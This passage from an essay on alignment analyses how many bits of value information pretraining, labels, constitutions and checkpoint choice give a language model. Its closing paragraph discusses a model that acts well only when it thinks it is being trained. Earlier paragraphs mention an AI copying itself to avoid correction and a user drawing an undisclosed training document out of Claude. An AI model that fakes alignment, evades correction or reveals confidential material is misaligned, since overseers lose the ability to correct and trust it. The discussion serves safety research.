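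A reader replied that a large number of values is less of a problem if pretraining covers most of them. Even if human values are large, complex and fragile, a model might be able to deduce nearly all of them from its pretraining text, and afterwards developers would only have to give it a pointer to them. The response was that a pointer is a compressed index into a large space of possibilities. Building the index means resolving the same ambiguity during pretraining, so the bound applies wherever the bits are paid. The reader agreed, but noted that 30 trillion tokens contain about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much cheaper than others. (At three bits per token the text would contain about 10¹⁴ bits, which is still about three times Ord's estimate of GPT-4's capacity.)

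Each of them is right about a different quantity. If V is the set of values, T the pretraining text and L the labels, then

I(V; T, L) = I(V; T) + I(V; L | T)

The bound limits the total on the left, but the reader's point concerns the last term, which is what developers still have to supply after the model has read the text. A large first term makes the last one small without changing the total. The bound also describes the worst case, and a model that has read a lot of human writing may start much closer to agreement than that.

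How much information about V the pretraining text can supply depends on whether people have written about V. Many novels and advice columns show that people like kindness when they are panicking. General text doesn't reveal whether a particular company wants its assistant to take sides on immigration, so the company has to supply those bits. Even for kindness, the text doesn't determine which of its many speakers the model should resemble.

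### Other ways people put values into a model

Comparison labels are only one way people tell a model what to favour. The table gives rough upper bounds on the information in the others, counting three bits per token of text. Only the constitution's length comes from a published source, and the other sizes are round numbers for illustration.

| Channel | Assumed size | Most bits people supply |
|---|---|---|
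| Mix of pretraining sources | 100 sources, each one's share set to the nearest percent | 660 |
| Filter for pretraining text | A written rule of 300 tokens | 900 |
| Instructions to annotators | 5,000 tokens | 15,000 |
| Choice of prompts | 10,000 from a pool of 100,000 | 47,000 |
| Published constitution | 35,000 tokens | 105,000 |
| Labels from an AI judge that applies the constitution | Any number of labels | None beyond the constitution |
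| Choice of checkpoint | One of 100 | 6.6 |

Decisions about pretraining text take few bits to specify but affect the prior for all later training. A rule such as "remove stories about AI systems that deceive people" fits in a sentence, and a classifier can apply it to trillions of tokens. If people label sample documents to train the classifier, each label adds at most one bit.

Annotators' instructions and labels contain overlapping information. If annotators follow a rule to always prefer the safe reply, their labels reflect that rule, so counting both the rule and the labels would count the same information twice. Labels add information beyond the instructions only where annotators use their own judgement, which includes their personal tastes.

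The upper bound on the information in prompts is high because it includes the choice between near-identical requests. The important bits are the ones that determine which subjects the prompts cover. If no training prompt asks about covering up a crime, no label can directly show how the model should respond to such a request. When users write the prompts, they partly determine the subjects.

A constitution sets out how a developer wants its model to behave and why. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document is crucial to training Anthropic's Claude models and directly shapes their behaviour. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that it is over 35,000 tokens long, which at three bits per token is at least 105,000 bits. This is less than the noise-adjusted total for Meta's comparisons, but nearly all of the document concerns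 conduct, and most of Meta's labels probably don't. A document like this may therefore be the largest deliberate source of value information in a model's training.

Some of those 105,000 bits came from AI models rather than people. The document lists several Claude models as authors, and their contributions draw on their own pretraining and tuning. A model that has read a lot of moral philosophy and company policy could also predict much of the wording, so the document would give it fewer new bits.

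Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses its constitution both to generate synthetic data and to rank responses. Training a model on such a text, or on documents derived from it, can store far more information in the model than a preference label does. Willison describes how, in late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its core values that was not in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document was part of the company's training. Reciting a document shows that a model knows it, but not that the model will follow it. In Baines's experiment, a model still endorsed its Charter in conversation after 164 contradictory examples had stopped it from following the Charter in practice.

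When an AI judge uses the constitution to rank replies, the data-processing inequality applies again, so even millions of labels contain no more information about the developers' wishes than the constitution and the judge's other instructions do. If the constitution requires "honest" replies but leaves a hard case open, the judge's answer depends on its pretraining, and the labels pass that answer on to the new model.

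Choosing among N checkpoints (saved versions of a model) supplies at most log₂ N bits, which is 6.6 bits for 100 versions and 10 for 1,024. Even this few bits can matter if the versions vary a lot. If a developer independently trains 100 versions whose scores on some trait follow a bell curve, the best one will on average score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Versions saved a few steps apart in one run are much more alike, so choosing among them gains less. The choice also favours only what the tests measure, and can't produce a trait that none of the versions has.

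### What a small number of bits leaves open

Training examples that fit two dispositions equally well do not change the prior odds between them, as in emergent misalignment and in the reward models built on Llama and Gemma. This is a practical version of the result by Skalse and colleagues that even infinite data can be consistent with several reward functions.

The rival goal that starts five bits ahead of the intended one would lose that lead after two correct labels on examples where the goals disagree, if labels are right 95% of the time. Each correct label supplies log₂(0.95/0.05), or about 4.2 bits, in favour of the intended goal, so two would put it ahead at odds of about 11 to 1. Real training would probably need many more.

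Finding examples that separate two dispositions is the hard part. Suppose they differ on one prompt in a million. A random sample of 10,000 training prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of those prompts, while a service with ten million conversations a day would meet about ten of them daily. Random testing would probably miss them too, especially with as few prompts as the 300 used to test LIMA.

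The number of possibilities left open can also be large. Suppose there are 40 kinds of situation in which a model could act in either of two ways, and the training data settle 25 of them. That leaves 2¹⁵, or 32,768, dispositions that fit the data perfectly. Fifteen more bits would be enough to choose one, but only if the developer knew which 15 situations to ask about. Otherwise, the model's behavior in those situations depends on the prior. That behavior may be good where the people who wrote the pretraining text faced similar situations and mostly agreed. It is harder to trust in situations nobody has faced, such as that of an AI system that could copy itself elsewhere to avoid correction, because most of the available text on that subject is fiction and speculation.

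Developers can't close these gaps by asking about everything. Nayebi's other lower bounds show that, under assumptions he considers natural, the number of bits needed also grows in proportion to the number of distinct situations that matter, which is often exponentially large. He recommends concentrating on the situations where mistakes would do the most harm, and testing them over several turns of conversation instead of with single questions. Developers then supply more of their information through their choice of questions, which works to the extent that they can guess where the dangerous differences lie.

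A model might behave well during training only because it recognises that it is in training, and pursue some other goal when it judges that it isn't. On every example that it recognises as training, its replies match those of a well-meaning model, so labels on those examples supply no bits about the difference, even when the developer asks the right questions. Bit counts don't show how much probability a real model's prior gives to such a disposition. Evidence about the disposition has to come from situations that the model takes to be real, or from its internal activity, which can differ between two models that give identical replies.
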